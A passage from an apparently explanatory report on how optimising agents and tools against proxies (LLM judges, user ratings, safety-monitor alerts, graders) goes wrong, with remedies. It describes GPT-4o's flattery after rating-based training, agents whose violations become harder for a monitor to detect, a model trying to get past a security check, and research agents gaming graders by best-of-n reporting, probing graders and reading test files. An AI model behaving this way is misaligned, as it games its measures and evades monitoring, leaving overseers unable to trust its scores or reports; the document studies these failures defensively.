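The new judge gave a third fewer false passes than the general one, although the paper describes the reduction as about half. The difference is three runs, which the new judge correctly failed and the general one passed. Those three runs also account for the whole difference in overall accuracy, which the paper reports as not statistically significant (*p* = 0.248), so the evidence for fewer false passes is no stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. The same small 7-billion-parameter model also served as both agent and judge, and a stronger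 judge might make fewer such mistakes to begin with.

Measuring false passes separately is still useful. Suppose that 100 of 200 runs really succeeded, and that two judges each make 20 mistakes. One wrongly fails 20 good runs, while the other wrongly passes 20 bad ones. Both are 90% accurate, but the first reports a success rate of 40% and the second reports 60%. With the second judge, an optimiser can raise its score by making failed runs look more like successes, for example with a tool that returns a confirmation whether or not it did anything. A team can check for this by comparing a sample of the judge's passes with the actual state of the orders or files.

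### User ratings as a target

Ratings may be no safer than error counts, even though they come from the people a tool should help. People rate what they can see, and they may prefer an answer that isn't good for them.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a few days after release, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed it.

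Users usually rate better answers higher, so the ratings were informative before OpenAI trained on them. The ratings became less informative when training favoured agreement itself, which also pleases people. A tool can go wrong in the same way as a model. If customers gave the best ratings when they got their money, an optimiser editing a refund tool to raise ratings might add advice to approve any claim that the customer repeats. Ratings would rise while the shop paid refunds it didn't owe.

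Ratings are safer for choosing which runs to read than as a goal. When many thumbs-down ratings follow calls to one tool, a maintainer may find a fault by reading those runs, and can then judge the repair by whether customers received the correct refunds.

### Training against a monitor

The number of alerts from a safety monitor is another tempting target. Suppose that agents exceed their authority in 100 of 10,000 runs and a monitor detects 80 of them. A company then trains the agent to cause fewer alerts, and the number falls to 8. There are at least two possible explanations:

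| | Runs that exceed authority | Share detected | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| The agent behaves better | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| The agent's violations are harder to detect | 100 | 8% | 8 |

Training reinforces whatever lowers the alert count, and an agent can lower it either by respecting its limits or by exceeding them in ways the monitor misses. The company can't tell from the count which has happened. The second can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. If some violations escape detection, training penalises them less, and they become a larger share of those that remain.

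The risk is greatest when the monitor relies on what an agent writes about its own reasons. In the OpenAI case described earlier, a model wrote that it was trying to get past a security check. Such statements are valuable evidence, but if training penalises them, they may disappear while the behaviour continues. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to hide models' reasoning from graders. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't directly reward a model for making it look harmless.

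Automatic tool redesign could weaken a monitor even if no model is trained. An optimiser that scores better when there are fewer alerts might select a tool that combines several steps in one call, simply because this hides the suspicious step from the monitor.

### When an optimiser finds real corrections

Optimising a measured score doesn't always lead to gaming. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to improve an agent's instructions in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and moves household objects. They divided the instructions into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for controlling its own behaviour. The optimiser could work on one part at a time.

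Editing only the control rules raised the number of successes on 134 held-out tasks from 86 (64.2%) to 102 (76.1%), a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.0046). Editing any of the other three parts alone made no significant difference. The new rules required the agent to stop repeating an action that had no effect, to open a closed container before taking something from it, to check that it was holding an object before trying to place it, and to stop once it had reached the goal. These are sensible corrections, and none exploits a weakness in the check for task success.

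In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same optimiser, GEPA, instead filled the prompt with lessons about particular tasks. This contrast suggests that the result depends on the tasks as well as the optimiser. Agents make the same few mistakes across household tasks, which a short rule can prevent, while the terminal tasks came from many different fields.

The study is weaker evidence about proxies than it appears. ALFWorld's check tests exactly whether the agent achieved the goal, so the measure and the goal are nearly the same, and there is little to exploit. The optimiser also edited only text, so it couldn't change a tool's code to hide errors the way the maintainer did in the order-lookup example. The experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter model, which may have been too weak to find an exploit even if there was one.

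Nguyen and colleagues also tested WebShop, an online shopping simulation that gives partial credit for products that nearly match a request. They consider this score easier to game. The optimiser accepted no changes there, even when it could use its whole budget on the control rules. They take this as a good sign, because it didn't adopt a strategy that fitted only the score. But the optimiser found no way to raise the score at all, so we learn little about what it would do if it found a way to game it. A search longer than the 64 runs allowed might also have had a different result.

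The ALFWorld result supports the conclusion that an optimiser can make useful repairs when the score it optimises closely matches the goal and what it can edit is strictly limited.

### Choosing a remedy for each mechanism

Outcome checks are the best remedy for causal Goodhart. In the order-lookup example, a maintainer who counted how many customers got the correct order information would have seen failures rise from 50 to 200. Outcome checks also limit extremal Goodhart, because a result that is too short to use will show up as a failed task. But they need a reliable record of what should have happened, which is easy to get for a refund and hard for a research summary. They are also subject to chance, so they don't fix regressional Goodhart, which calls for fresh held-out tasks.

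**Measures left out of the optimisation** can show when it has neglected something that matters. The content score was not part of Netflix's reward formula, and it gave the only sign that answers on the developer tools server might have become worse. A team could similarly optimise for completed tasks and track answer length, complaints or completeness of results as separate checks. These checks lose their value if the team uses them to choose between versions. For example, a team that tries twenty versions and keeps the one with no drop in content score has made that score part of the target. It is better to consult such measures rarely and treat a worse result as a reason to read traces.

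Read-only graders address adversarial Goodhart by preventing both the agent and the optimiser from rewriting the grading program to raise the score. But Akhbari describes exploits by nine research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that didn't require editing a grader. The middle column shows how each exploit might look in work on tools.

| What the agents did | A similar problem with tools | Protection |
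|---|---|---|
| Ran a method many times and shared only the best result | An optimiser reports the best of ten test runs | Require several runs and report how much they vary |
| Submitted both possible answers and compared the scores | An agent calls a grader repeatedly to learn what it accepts | Limit the feedback that the grader gives |
| Ran the tests directly to get the answers | An agent has a tool that can open the test files | Keep the tests where the agent can't reach them |
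| Found shortcuts in the data, such as the most common answer | A tool's default value happens to suit most of the test tasks | Check the tasks for such patterns |

The last exploit is the hardest to catch, because a shortcut may work just as well on held-out tasks from the same source. If most refunds in a company's test set are for damaged goods, a tool that always enters "damaged" as the reason will do well on the held-out half too. Tasks from another period or group of customers would be a better test.

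**Reading traces** can help with all four mechanisms because it shows how a score rose. A maintainer who reads a few runs of the order lookup will soon see agents telling customers that their orders don't exist. Reading is a good way to discover unexpected problems, but a small sample may miss rare ones, so it is a poor way to measure them. It works less well against adversarial Goodhart if the reader trusts the agent's account, because a polished confirmation can fool a person as easily as an LLM judge. The reader should therefore compare the agent's claims with what the tools returned.

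Teams can protect a monitor by not using its alerts to score agents or tools. They can still use an alert to find and repair a broken tool, but the difference between repairing and scoring isn't always clear in practice. If a team always withdraws versions that cause more alerts, then over many releases it will keep those that cause fewer, including any whose violations the monitor can't see.

A team can test for this by having people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. In the earlier example, 1,000 such runs would contain about nine violations if the agent's violations had become harder to detect, but probably none if the agent had really improved. Reading that many runs takes a lot of work, and the estimate depends on how well the readers recognize violations, but it can distinguish between two explanations that would produce the same alert count.
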